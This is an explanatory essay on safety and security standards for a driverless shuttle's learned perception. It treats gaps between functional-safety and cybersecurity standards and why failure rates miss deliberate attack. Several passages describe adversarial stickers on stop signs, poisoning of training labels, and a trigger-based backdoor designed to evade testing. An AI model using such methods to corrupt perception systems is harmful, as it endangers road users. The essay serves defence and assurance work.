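# Assuring machine-learned perception and planning against deliberate attack under functional safety and cybersecurity standards

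## Learned perception, hostile inputs and the two families of standards

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that a machine is acceptably safe to use. For electronically controlled machines, engineers do this mostly under functional safety standards, which were developed for parts that wear out and software that contains mistakes. A separate family of cybersecurity standards covers deliberate attacks. A driverless vehicle needs both, but some of its software fits neither family well, because its developers trained it on examples instead of writing its rules, and because a stranger on the pavement can sometimes fool it while every component works as built.

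The running example, whose figures are invented, is a driverless urban shuttle with a top speed of 50 km/h. A camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect pedestrians at up to 60 m, and the software processes ten frames a second. At full speed the shuttle covers 60 m in about 4.3 seconds, so perception has about 43 frames in which to find a person standing at the edge of its range. The operator runs 10,000 shuttles for 2,000 hours a year each, so the fleet drives 20 million hours and processes about 720 billion frames a year.

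### From the sensors to the brakes

The shuttle's software is modular, with a separate program for each stage that passes its output to the next. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement as a pipeline that runs from the sensors through perception and planning to control. The alternative is to train one large network that goes straight from images to steering.

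The camera supplies colour and texture, which the software needs to read signs and traffic lights, but it estimates distance poorly and works less well in low light and bad weather. The lidar measures distance precisely but doesn't record colour. Perception software merges the two streams (sensor fusion) into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 42 m ahead near the left kerb. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

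Perception errors pass down this chain even when every later stage works correctly. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, prediction has nobody to track, and the planner holds 50 km/h, which is the correct decision for an empty road. An engineer who inspected only the planner would find nothing to fix. Planning can also contain learned models, in which case a developer has to worry about errors arising in both perception and planning.

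### What "learned" does to the specification

Conventional safety equipment is designed to meet a written rule. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of functional safety (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that should open within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to stop a pressure vessel rupturing. Anyone with a pressure gauge and a stopwatch can test whether the valve meets this rule.

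The shuttle's developers want a report of every pedestrian within 60 m, but nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. The developers therefore collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the marks. Then they measure how often the model is right on images kept out of training. For driving, the model is usually a deep neural network, a stack of many simple calculations. Dede and colleagues note that such networks have limited theoretical guarantees and that people cannot easily interpret how they reach their results.

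The training set therefore specifies part of what written rules used to specify. Where the set has no examples, the developers have specified nothing, but the model still produces an output. Anyone who can alter the examples can alter the specification without changing the code.

Specification was a weak point long before machine learning. IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which found that specification was the primary cause of 44% of them. For driving, the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which an automated vehicle hit an overturned truck on a highway. Preliminary studies suggested that the truck's white roof may have registered on the cameras as an overexposed part of the scene. If so, the vehicle crashed because it met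 a scene its system could not handle, without any component failure or attack.

### Adversarial inputs and poisoned training data

An attacker can try to produce such a scene deliberately. An *adversarial input* is anything an attacker places in the scene or sends to a sensor to make a learned component err. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, put a sticker on a stop sign. A human driver would still have seen a stop sign, but a traffic sign recognition system classified it as "end of speed limit".

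*Poisoned training data* consists of training examples that an attacker has altered or added so that the trained model misbehaves. Suppose someone with access to the shuttle's training images relabels a few hundred night-time pictures of pedestrians as "empty road". If the change takes hold, the trained model will miss people after dark more often than it should, though careful testing at night might reveal the problem. A *backdoor* is misbehaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, which makes it harder to find. For example, the attacker could add pictures of pedestrians under yellow umbrellas, all labelled "empty road". The model may then detect everybody except people under yellow umbrellas. Tests without yellow umbrellas will not reveal the fault, but the attacker can choose when one appears in front of the shuttle.

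The sticker acts on a finished model while it is in use, whereas poisoning happens during training, possibly months before anything happens on a road. This difference matters for defence because nothing in the shuttle's surroundings has to look suspicious while the attacker is altering its training data, and controls on that data do not prevent someone from putting a sticker on a sign.

Attacks also differ in how they reach the model. With the sticker, the attacker changes the scene, and the camera records it accurately. Other attacks come through the computer network. The Joint Research Centre recounts work from 2019 in which Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, broke remotely into the software of a commercial car with driver assistance and turned its steering wheel. The Centre also describes a possible attack on training, in which an intruder injects corrupted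 data into the link between vehicles and their manufacturer, the manufacturer trains on it, and an over-the-air update sends the altered model to the whole fleet. Training data could conceivably be poisoned through the scene too, if a model is trained on the fleet's own recordings and somebody stages objects along the fleet's routes.

In practice, attackers can combine the two routes. Keen's researchers also found patterns that made the car's lane-keeping function steer into the oncoming lane, using only the outputs of the learned models. The Joint Research Centre notes that an attacker can get those outputs by gaining access to the car's computers. An attacker might therefore break into one vehicle, work out a pattern at leisure and in private, and then use it on the street against other vehicles. An intrusion detector on the shuttle would not detect this attack, because nobody would have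 broken into the shuttle.

For this reason, a claim that a model "resists attack" means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can reach, can change and wants. For the shuttle, it might say that the attacker has a copy of the perception software and can run it as often as they like, can put up posters along the route but cannot touch the vehicle or its data, and wants the shuttle to drive on when someone is crossing. If the same attacker also had access to the training images, most of the evidence gathered under the first threat model would no longer be relevant.

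### Safety standards and their grades

A *safety standard* sets requirements for preventing harm from faults and design errors. IEC 61508 is the general one for electronic and programmable equipment. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, traces it to the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays and many engineers doubted they could trust software with safety. One objection was that a software fault can stay hidden for years until particular operating conditions trigger it. The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. ISO 26262, published in 2011, adapts its approach to road vehicles.

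Both standards separate two kinds of failure. A *random hardware failure* comes from physical wear or chance, such as a corroded contact, and engineers can estimate its hourly rate from records of similar parts. A *systematic failure* comes from a flaw in the specification, design, data or manufacture, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The shuttle's camera failing from heat is a random failure. Its model missing people in wheelchairs, because the training set had hardly any, is a systematic failure that all 10,000 shuttles share.

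Engineers then assign each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) based on how much risk it has to control. In IEC 61508 the levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. A level applies to a function, such as detecting a pedestrian and braking, not to a component. In an example from IEC's overview, an accident that kills one person happens about once in ten years without protection. A SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years.

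Each level has a numerical target. For rarely used functions, such as an emergency shutdown, the target is a probability of failing when called on. For functions in frequent or continuous use, such as pedestrian detection, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The rates in the second column below come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as set out in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), an explainer from a certification company. The third column is that rate multiplied by the shuttle fleet's 20 million hours.

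| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year across the shuttle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 to 2 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 20 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 20 to 200 |

ISO 26262 has its own automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D. An engineer assigns one by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the situation, and how well the people involved could avoid the accident. In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016), which works from the 2011 edition, gives hardware targets of below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C. It lists below 10⁻⁷ as only a recommendation for ASIL B and gives no target for ASIL A.

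The article shows how an engineer calculates a hardware failure rate. In an electric steering system, the chip that drives the motor fails dangerously about 28 times in a billion hours. A check on the motor current catches 90% of those failures and cuts the power. That leaves 2.8 per billion hours, against an ASIL D allowance of 10 for the whole steering function. The engineer adds the cases where the check itself has failed first, then repeats the calculation for every other part. The calculation doesn't cover errors caused by a sticker on a road sign or a gap in the training data.

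Sources disagree on whether software should be assigned a failure rate. *In Compliance* takes the common view that probabilistic methods cannot model systematic failures, since a software fault produces the same failure every time its conditions occur. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, rejects this inference. He argues that even if a fault always causes a failure under its conditions, those conditions occur at random, so the failures do too and a rate makes sense. Thomas seems right about ordinary operation, and his reasoning also applies to a learned model that encounters unusual pedestrians by chance. It also shows that the rate depends on how the inputs arise.

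Such a rate is hard to measure. If dangerous failures occur at a rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). To be 99% confident that the true rate is no worse than *r*, a tester needs that chance to fall to 1%, which takes *t* = 4.6/*r* hours without a failure. For the ASIL D figure of 10⁻⁸, that is 460 million hours, or 23 years of driving by the entire shuttle fleet. Thomas concludes that nobody can produce scientifically valid evidence for a claim below 10⁻⁴ an hour, which rules out such evidence for every SIL in the table.

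A large fleet weakens that conclusion slightly. The shuttles would log the 460,000 hours needed for the bottom of SIL 1 in under nine days, although they would already be carrying passengers. But Thomas's calculation also assumes that future inputs resemble past ones, that someone detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and that nobody changed the software. It no longer holds if the model is retrained or an attacker deliberately supplies inputs unlike the past ones.

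The standards deal with this mostly by prescribing methods, which for software means particular ways of specifying, designing, documenting and testing it, with stricter demands at higher levels. Thomas finds at best a weak correlation between those methods and failure rates in service. An ASIL D label on software therefore indicates how rigorously a team worked, not how often the software fails.

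### Security standards

A *security standard* sets out how to protect systems from deliberate attack. IEC 62443 covers industrial automation, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers road vehicles, including their components, software and interfaces, throughout their life. Under these standards, engineers ask who might attack, by what route and with what result, rather than what can fail. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* (2023), guidance from Britain's protective security authority, uses intention to distinguish harm from random, unintentional events, which is a safety concern, from harm caused by hostile acts, which is a security concern.

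Cybersecurity has no counterpart to the SIL table, because no handbook lists attack rates per billion hours. ISO/SAE 21434 instead uses a rating called *attack feasibility*, which measures how easily someone could carry out a given attack.

NPSA also holds that a *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, is incomplete until it considers security. For an attack through the network, the work is fairly clear. The security team looks for how an intruder could get in, and the safety team works out what the intruder could make the vehicle do. It is less clear who should handle the sticker on the stop sign. A safety engineer would find no failed component in the shuttle, and a security engineer would find no intrusion in its logs, so each could sign off their own work and leave the sticker to the other.

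## Finding out what the standards require about attacks and learned components

To find out who has to deal with the sticker, an engineer would start with the scope clauses, which state what each document covers. For the shuttle, the engineer would check whether a document covers deliberate attack and whether it covers components that are trained instead of programmed. Few documents cover both, and those that do contain little that an assessor could enforce.

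The letters in a document's name also show what kind of document it is. An International Standard contains requirements that a product can meet or fail. A Technical Specification (TS) or a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) can contain them too, but committees issue these with less agreement, often because the field is still developing. A Technical Report (TR) contains only information, so a developer cannot claim to conform to one.

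### IEC 61508 and malevolent action

The shuttle is a road vehicle, so its developers would work to ISO 26262 and not directly to IEC 61508. IEC 61508 is still worth reading first, because ISO 26262 derives from it and the IEC committee is now revising what it covers on artificial intelligence and security. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the final text of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still listed the edition as in development after the vote. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. This forecast deserves little weight, because the same page gives 2026 as the expected date for an earlier draft that IEC circulated in February 2025.

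The scope clause in IEC's 2025 draft of part 1 "requires malevolent and unauthorised actions to be considered during hazard and risk analysis". It also excludes the precautions that may be needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging a safety system or otherwise impairing it. The 2010 edition contains much the same two provisions. A team following the standard therefore has to write down that somebody might alter a road sign and work out what would happen next, but the standard doesn't set a requirement for how well the machine must withstand the alteration. The draft refers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security for security requirements, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security work.

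IEC changed one phrase between the 2025 draft and the abstract of the final text that affects whether the standard's requirements cover a sticker on a road sign. The draft disclaimed requirements for malevolent action "arising from a cybersecurity risk", while the abstract has "a security risk". Under the draft wording, an engineer could argue that a sticker has nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the disclaimer did not apply and the standard's ordinary requirements applied in full. That argument is harder to make now, since most people would consider tampering with a road sign a security matter. The draft also called it "essential" to take measures in every relevant phase of development and use once a cybersecurity assessment had found a reasonably foreseeable risk. The abstract lacks that sentence, but the published text may still include it, since an abstract is shorter than the clause.

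Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, does not accept this arrangement. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, an October 2022 mailing-list message about an earlier draft, he wrote that the draft left cybersecurity out "essentially completely", and that he had reduced his part in the standard's maintenance teams from December 2019 because of how they handled the issue.

The committee had reasonable grounds to refer engineers to other documents for security requirements. Such requirements in a safety standard could contradict those in the security standards, and they would become outdated in a document that goes about sixteen years between editions. But referring engineers elsewhere only works if the other documents cover the attack in question.

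### IEC 62443 and the principles of IEC TR 63069

An engineer using the IEC 62443 series divides an industrial plant into zones, identifies the connections between them, and sets a security level from 1 to 4 for each zone. Level 1 means protection against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 means protection against people with specialist skills, large resources and strong motivation. These levels are the closest security equivalent to safety integrity levels (SILs), but they grade the attacker and don't specify a failure rate.

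Most of the controls concern computers and networks, such as checking who a user is, restricting data flows and keeping software intact. One requirement obliges a control system to validate the syntax and content of inputs that directly affect its actions. The usual examples of invalid input are out-of-range values, missing data and malformed messages. A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it would pass all such checks because its data is complete, correctly formatted and within range. The series has no requirements specifically for trained models.

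IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, based on three principles. First, security measures should protect the safety functions from threats, and safety engineers should evaluate those functions assuming the security measures work. Second, safety measures should not weaken security. Third, the two sets of measures should be compatible. For example, a lockout after repeated wrong passwords should not keep an operator from shutting down a plant in an emergency.

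The first principle's assumption that countermeasures are effective simplifies safety analysis in a factory. Nobody could calculate a relay's failure rate if any relay might have been sabotaged, so the safety engineer relies on the fence, the locked cabinet and the firewall. The report calls the protected area a security environment. The shuttle's stop sign stands on a public street, where the operator has no fence or cabinet to protect it. If the shuttle's safety engineers still assume effective countermeasures, they will leave the sticker out of their evaluation even though nobody has dealt with it. In the same message, Ladkin called the report "awful" and wrote that some people in Germany had been trying to fix it.

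### Technology classes for learned software

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gap. For class III, nobody can identify a sufficient set of methods.

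According to the report's introduction, some models are much easier to assure because a known scientific relationship links their inputs to their outputs, so they can be transparent and close to complete. It is hard to show that a model without such a relationship is compatible with safety requirements. Suppose the shuttle has a small learned model that estimates brake temperature from speed and brake pressure. An engineer can plot the whole function, compare it with the physics, and probably put the model in class I. The pedestrian detector is in class II at best, because no physics determines which pixels make up a pedestrian.

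Since the classes depend on what methods are available, the same model might fall into different classes for different threats. For pedestrians whom the shuttle meets by chance, its developers could plausibly argue for class II by combining testing on unseen images, monitoring in service and a second sensor. Those methods may not be enough if someone is searching for an input that defeats the detector. If no other methods are adequate, the detector belongs in class III for that threat. This is an inference from the definitions, but it means that a developer who claims class II for a model should also provide a threat model.

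TR 5469 also grades how directly a use of AI affects safety. The pedestrian detector is at the most direct usage level, A1, because its output feeds an automatic safety decision. An AI comfort function that made the shuttle swerve more often would be at level C, because it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.

TR 5469 has a clause on resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs. The clause is about one page long and includes a passage on adversarial machine learning. Other clauses cover robust learning and the protection of data and parameters. TR 5469 therefore addresses both attacks and learned components, but as a technical report it cannot set requirements for either.

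The third edition of IEC 61508 could make the standard's application to software depend on these classes. Under the 2025 draft of part 1, the standard applies to class I software as it stands, and to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft omits class III, apart from a note that engineers can apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware it runs on. BSI, the British standards body, released the corresponding draft of part 3, on software, for comment, and that draft lists all three classes as within scope.

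This could be an editing slip. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, and in IEC's 2025 draft of part 4, one of the numbers given in part 1 is the definition of "direct verification", a term about software tools. But whether class III is in scope matters a lot. According to the draft of part 1, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet a team that has met every requirement may still claim that its safety function achieves the numerical target. If class III is in scope, the developers of a component that no known method can assure might be able to make that claim.

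The abstracts of the final texts do not settle the matter. The one for part 1 mentions a clarification of scope on AI and describes the related requirements as limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. IEC's 2026 entry for part 3 lists ten significant changes, and the classes are not among them. One of the ten is a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition that phrase meant software whose behaviour depends on configuration data, such as a table of settings, so the annex may not be about machine learning. Anyone planning to rely on the new edition for a learned component needs to compare the scope clauses of parts 1 and 3 once both are published.

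Another problem with the class II route is that TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is unfinished. According to BSI, a joint working group of the international AI and functional safety committees is writing it. Part 1 contains the requirements and, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, is meant for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. It entered the work programme in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC. Part 3 contains worked examples and some general discussion of how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of part 3 on 11 April 2026. This is an early stage, and later drafts can differ considerably. If IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, developers of class II software will have permission to use the route before it is available.

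### The road-vehicle documents

The current (2018) edition of ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems, meaning failures or behaviour the designers did not intend. On attacks, it mainly requires organisations to maintain communication between functional safety, cybersecurity and other relevant disciplines. A non-binding annex suggests that safety engineers could describe the hazards they have found, so that security engineers know which attacks could injure people, and that security engineers could report threats the hazard analysis missed. An assessor can check that this communication takes place, but has no basis in this clause for insisting that it cover specific attacks, such as stickers designed to fool a perception system.

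ISO 26262 was not designed for learned components. Its software requirements depend on engineers being able to trace each requirement through a design to units of code, but the shuttle's perception model consists of millions of parameters that no engineer chose individually. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a certification company's blog post that is now almost three years old, forecast a third edition in 2027.

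ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. The overturned truck in Taiwan, with its overexposed white roof, would be a typical case if the early explanation is right. The standard suits learned perception well. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

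ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers those cybersecurity threats. Engineers list the vehicle's assets, such as a braking message or a software update, and decide which properties of each need protection: confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat scenario is something that could compromise one of those properties and cause damage as a result. The standard doesn't prescribe any particular technology or set specific requirements for learned components.

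The fourth document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), does concentrate on learned components. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctioning AI and ISO 21448 to AI that works as built but performs inadequately, and an annex covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Its stated scope is the risk that a vehicle behaves unsafely because an AI element gives inadequate outputs ("output insufficiencies"), contains a systematic error or has a random hardware error. The committee concluded that it could not give detailed requirements for the process or the product because applications vary widely and the technology is changing quickly. The document instead offers principles from which each project builds its own argument that the AI elements are safe.

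ISO/PAS 8800 lists robustness among the "safety-related properties" of AI systems. The committee took these properties from ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary, which defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. Read literally, that includes an attack. But the annex on these properties is only two pages long, the table of related documents includes no security standard, and no heading in the table of contents mentions attack. Individual clauses may well discuss hostile inputs. However, the committee declined to set detailed requirements for accidental errors, so it is unlikely to have specified how strong an attack the shuttle must survive.

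ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. The catalogue lists two preliminary revision projects as abandoned, so the form of the next edition is unclear. The table gives the status of each document as of November 2026.

| Document | Deliberate attack | Learned components | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition | Hazard and risk analysis only | Classes I and II; drafts conflict on III | Final vote closed |
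| IEC 62443 | Yes, mainly through computers and networks | Nothing specific | In force |
| IEC TR 63069 | Coordination with safety work | Nothing specific | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | One short clause | Yes | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | General considerations in part 3 | Yes | Part 3 at committee draft in April 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Communication with security staff | Not designed for them | In force |
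| ISO 21448 | Excludes cybersecurity threats | Some guidance | In force |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Yes | Nothing specific | In force |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not mentioned in the scope | Yes | Published, marked for revision |

Other industries have similar gaps. In rail, an April 2026 draft amendment to the software standard EN 50716 (iTeh Standards, *Railway Applications*) adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It explains that developers cannot trace system requirements into a trained model, and that the training data probably omit some possible inputs, so it is hard to show how much of the model's behaviour a test has covered. It encourages AI mainly in development tools and functions that are not critical to safety. The scope of the machinery standard IEC 62061 excludes specific security measures and refers to a separate technical report (IEC, 2021). In aviation, the security process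 standard DO-326A covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" with aircraft systems, which regulators take to exclude physical attacks. A sticker on an airport sign would fall outside the standard even if an aircraft's camera misread the sign.

### Which standard covers a sticker on a stop sign?

Suppose the shuttle approaches a junction at 50 km/h and somebody has put a sticker on the stop sign. The camera takes an accurate picture, but the model classifies the sign as "end of speed limit", and the planner keeps the shuttle moving into crossing traffic. Investigators later find no failed part and no trace of an intruder on the vehicle's network.

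ISO/SAE 21434 is the obvious candidate, because a person did this on purpose. The standard leaves the team to identify its own assets, so two security engineers could apply it correctly and still disagree about whether it covers this attack. One could object that a threat scenario needs an asset with a compromised property, and that every asset in the shuttle is intact, since the image is faithful, the software is the approved version, and no message has been altered. The other could reply that the model's output is an asset whose integrity matters because the planner acts on it, and that the attacker has controlled it through the camera, which is as much an interface to the vehicle as a network socket is. The second engineer has the better argument, because a list of assets isn't much use if it omits the thing an attacker most wants to control. But a team that wrote its list with networks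 in mind could omit the model's output and still follow the procedure.

A safety engineer might prefer ISO 21448, which covers cases where the vehicle worked as built but something in the scene exposed a weakness in its perception. Snow, graffiti or a sticker advertising a band could also cover part of a sign, and ISO 21448 clearly applies to those. However, it excludes cybersecurity threats. If the malicious sticker counts as one, the team needs ISO/SAE 21434 to cover it. If the team's security engineers have decided that it isn't a cybersecurity threat, the exclusion does not apply. But if the safety engineers assume it is a cybersecurity threat and the security engineers assume it isn't, nobody analyses the sticker, and each group can cite a scope clause in its defence.

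Dividing the work by motive is also a poor fit for the engineering. A model processes the same pixels whether a vandal or an advertiser placed the sticker, and if it misreads both, one repair would fix both. Motive does affect how often the problem arises, because an innocent sticker would cause a misreading only by chance, whereas an attacker can look for a pattern that works and put it at a busy junction. Testing with ordinary graffiti therefore provides little evidence about the malicious case, even though the weakness is the same.

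The definitions in IEC 61508 suggest another reading, in which the weakness is a systematic failure. The standard's definition, which TR 5469 reprints, says that engineers can eliminate such a failure only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. The misread sign fits this definition if the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same image. Developers would then have to deal with the model's weakness as they would any other design fault, and the security disclaimer would only relieve them of guarding the sign. Someone defending a narrower scope would answer that the failure occurs only because an unauthorised person has impaired the safety system, so resistance to such interference is one of the precautions that the standard leaves out. The text allows either interpretation, but treating the weakness as a systematic failure seems more sensible,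 because otherwise a developer could disown a known fault by pointing out that someone might exploit it.

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to covering the repair itself. Its scope includes inadequate outputs from a learned component, such as "End of speed limit" here, whatever made the input unusual. But it leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and its methods start from safety requirements on the AI component. If the vehicle-level analysis never considered a malicious sticker, the developers of the sign-reading model will not get a requirement to resist one.

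The readings conflict less if the team separates the hazard from its cause. "The shuttle fails to stop at a junction" is a hazardous event, and the safety engineers have to rate it under ISO 26262 whatever causes it. The security engineers can better judge who might attack the sign, what they would need to know and how easily they could do it, and ISO/SAE 21434 gives them a procedure for that. The perception developers then need a requirement that combines both assessments and states what range of stickers the model must withstand. They can use ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to work on it. None of the four documents clearly obliges a team to divide the work this way, so the shuttle's developers would have to write the division into their own safety and cybersecurity plans and name a person responsible for attacks made by altering the scene.

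## Why a failure-rate target does not cover an attacker

An assessor will probably ask the person responsible for defending against the sticker for a failure rate, because the shuttle's other safety functions have one. Engineers can give an hourly rate for a camera overheating or a brake valve sticking. Nobody can give a comparable rate for the sticker, even with more data, because a failure rate is valid only under particular conditions, and an attacker can change them.

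### What a rate per hour takes for granted

A claim that pedestrian detection fails dangerously once in 100 million hours predicts next year's failure rate only if next year's conditions resemble those behind the figure. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin gives the example of a programmable safety switch that cuts the power when current leaks to earth. Experience suggests that it malfunctions about once a year, and the safety analysis accepts this. Then an intruder gets in through a smart meter and reprograms the switch to malfunction. Somebody resets it, and the next day the intruder does the same. The switch now malfunctions once a day instead of once a year, although no part has aged.

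A rate also assumes that inputs arrive by chance. If an accident needs three unrelated events, each occurring in one hour out of a thousand, they coincide in one hour out of a billion, and an analyst would normally ignore the combination. *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle* (Thomas, 2015) points out that this reasoning fails where cyber attack is a credible threat, because an attacker might be able to create any pattern of unlikely events. The paper is about computer-based systems in general, but the point applies at least as well to driving on a street. Low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian standing in front of a confusing poster rarely coincide by accident, but an attacker can put up the poster and wait for the sun and the rain.

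The third assumption is that separate channels fail independently, and it was doubtful even without attackers. Thomas describes N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. If the versions failed independently, three that each fail once in a thousand demands would all fail together only once in a billion. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson undermined that assumption, as did later analyses. Two perception models trained on similar images could easily share weaknesses too. An attacker can search for an input that defeats both channels instead of waiting for a shared weakness to turn up.

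### Average and worst-case failure

The difference between chance and attack is easy to write down. Divide everything the shuttle might encounter into kinds of input, such as "adult crossing in daylight" or "child beside a parked van at dusk". Let *wᵢ* be the share of inputs that are of kind *i*, and *fᵢ* the probability that the model fails on one of them. Under chance, the overall probability of failure is

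*P*(chance) = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … = Σ *wᵢfᵢ*

Rare kinds add little to this sum. A kind with weight 10⁻⁹ and failure probability 0.9 adds only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The fleet processes 720 billion frames in a year, and about 720 of them would be of this kind, which is 72 seconds of driving spread over 10,000 shuttles.

An attacker replaces the weights. Suppose they can produce the kinds of input in some set *R* and choose a share *qᵢ* for each. The failure probability is then Σ *qᵢfᵢ* over that set. Since this is an average of the *fᵢ*, it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the attacker reaches the largest by producing nothing else:

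*P*(attack) → the largest *fᵢ* in *R*

When an attacker chooses the input, the weight of 10⁻⁹ no longer applies, and the model fails nine times in ten. If an attacker supplies only a share *a* of all inputs, the total failure probability is (1 − *a*) × *P*(chance) + *a* × *P*(attack). Raising the frequency of this kind of input from one in a billion to one in a million therefore raises its contribution to the total a thousandfold, to 9 × 10⁻⁷.

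Even 0.9 may be too optimistic, because each *fᵢ* is an average. Suppose the model fails on one in a million pictures of adults crossing in daylight. If an attacker can find one of those failing pictures and recreate it closely enough on the street, the failure probability becomes 1, and a single failing input is enough for this. Real attackers have less control, since a sticker changes only part of the picture and the camera approaches it from changing distances.

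Researchers call the two quantities adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, explains that work on adversarial robustness checks whether any input within a stated distance of a given one fails, or looks for the worst such input. Work on probabilistic robustness estimates what proportion of nearby inputs fail when they follow a stated distribution. Zhao links the adversarial measure to malicious settings and security, and the probabilistic one to benign settings and safety. That division is reasonable for choosing a measurement, but it doesn't help much with the shuttle, which may encounter both dirt and attackers on the same street.

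Training involves a similar choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle, and training against worst-case changes as robust but overly conservative. It proposes a compromise that enforces robustness to most changes instead of all of them. Robustness to most changes is a sensible goal for rain and dirt on the lens, but a much weaker one against an attacker who is looking for the remaining changes.

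Both probabilistic methods depend on knowing how the changes are distributed. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a conservative estimate of risk when that distribution is unknown. But an estimate that had to hold for every possible distribution would also have to hold for the one consisting entirely of the worst input, which would make it a worst-case measure.

### A reliability model weighted by expected use

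Zhao and colleagues first built the chance formula into a reliability model for learned classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Dong, Huang and colleagues presented a fuller version in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). An assessor divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. The assessor then estimates from operational data how often inputs fall in each cell (the operational profile), and tests random points in each cell to find what share the classifier gets wrong. The probability of misclassifying a random input is the product of these two figures, summed over all cells.

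Dong and colleagues estimated a model's error probability on an artificial set of points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. Counting all cells equally gave 0.0030. Weighting them by expected use raised the estimate to 0.0049, because the points were densest near the boundary between the two classes, where the model made most of its mistakes. For a model trained in the usual way on images of handwritten digits, the weighting made the estimate much lower. That can only happen if the model fails more often in cells where inputs seldom fall. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but an attacker would look for failures in those same cells.

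Their case for using an average is strong. They argue that checking whether any failing input exists is neither necessary nor realistic, since every application accepts some risk and hardly any model resists every possible change to every input. On a small ground robot that reads traffic signs, worst-case training also reduced the detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81 (1 is perfect), and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large could make the robot less reliable overall. An operator worried only about chance failures might sensibly keep the less robust model.

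The assumptions behind the estimate are much harder to defend once an attacker chooses the inputs. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected data represent expected use and that inputs within a cell are equally likely. Most cells contain no data and therefore no labels, so the method treats the model's majority answer in each of them as correct. If an attacker designed a poster that made the model report an empty road throughout one such cell, the method would record the cell as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption for a model that performs very badly in some regions.

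With real images, there are far too many cells to test them all, so testers cover only a sample of regions around images they already have. A new kind of attack may use inputs far from all of those regions. The method can still provide good evidence about expected use, but the result does not measure resistance to attack.

### Two channels and one attacker

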